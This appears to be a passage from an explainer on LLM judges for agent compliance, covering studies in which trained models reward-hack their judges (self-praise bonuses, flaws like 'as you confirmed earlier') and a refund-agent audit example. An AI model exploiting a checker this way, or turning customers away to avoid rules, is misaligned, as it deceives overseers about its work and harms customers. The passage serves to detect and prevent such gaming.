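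Many teams also rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled runs. As Li points out, this detects changes in the judge but not new mistakes it makes when a new agent behaves differently. People will find those mistakes only if they keep labelling recent conversations.

### Training against the checker

Training is the most demanding use of a judge's scores, because the agent can learn whatever raises them. PROBE's auditor learned to produce conversations that its judge misread. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem by training Qwen3-4B on scores from a Qwen3.5-27B judge plus a bonus for a feature irrelevant to the task, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus. Its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled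 off or fell. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still be exploited. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems and found that the more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often. A flaw matters only if the model produces the bad answers that the judge wrongly accepts, so they multiplied how often the untrained model produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited its judge, it first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The researchers had taught the model some of these bad answers beforehand, so it might take longer to find natural flaws.

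A developer could run the same audit on the refund agent. Suppose the judge accepts "as you confirmed earlier" as proof of confirmation in 60% of cases where the customer confirmed nothing, and the agent already writes this in 2% of conversations. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.2%. A flaw that always causes a wrong verdict but occurs in 0.1% of conversations gives only 0.1%, so the developer should fix the first flaw before training starts.

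When compliance scores are used for training, a program should compute the reward for any rule it can check exactly. The reward must exclude "not applicable" verdicts, or the agent could learn to turn customers away so that fewer rules apply. People need to label fresh samples of the agent's runs during training, since earlier labels don't cover newly learned behaviour. The final evaluation needs human labels or a checker that wasn't used in training. The same applies when a developer keeps editing the system prompt until the compliance score goes up, although this is less likely than training to exploit the checker's errors.
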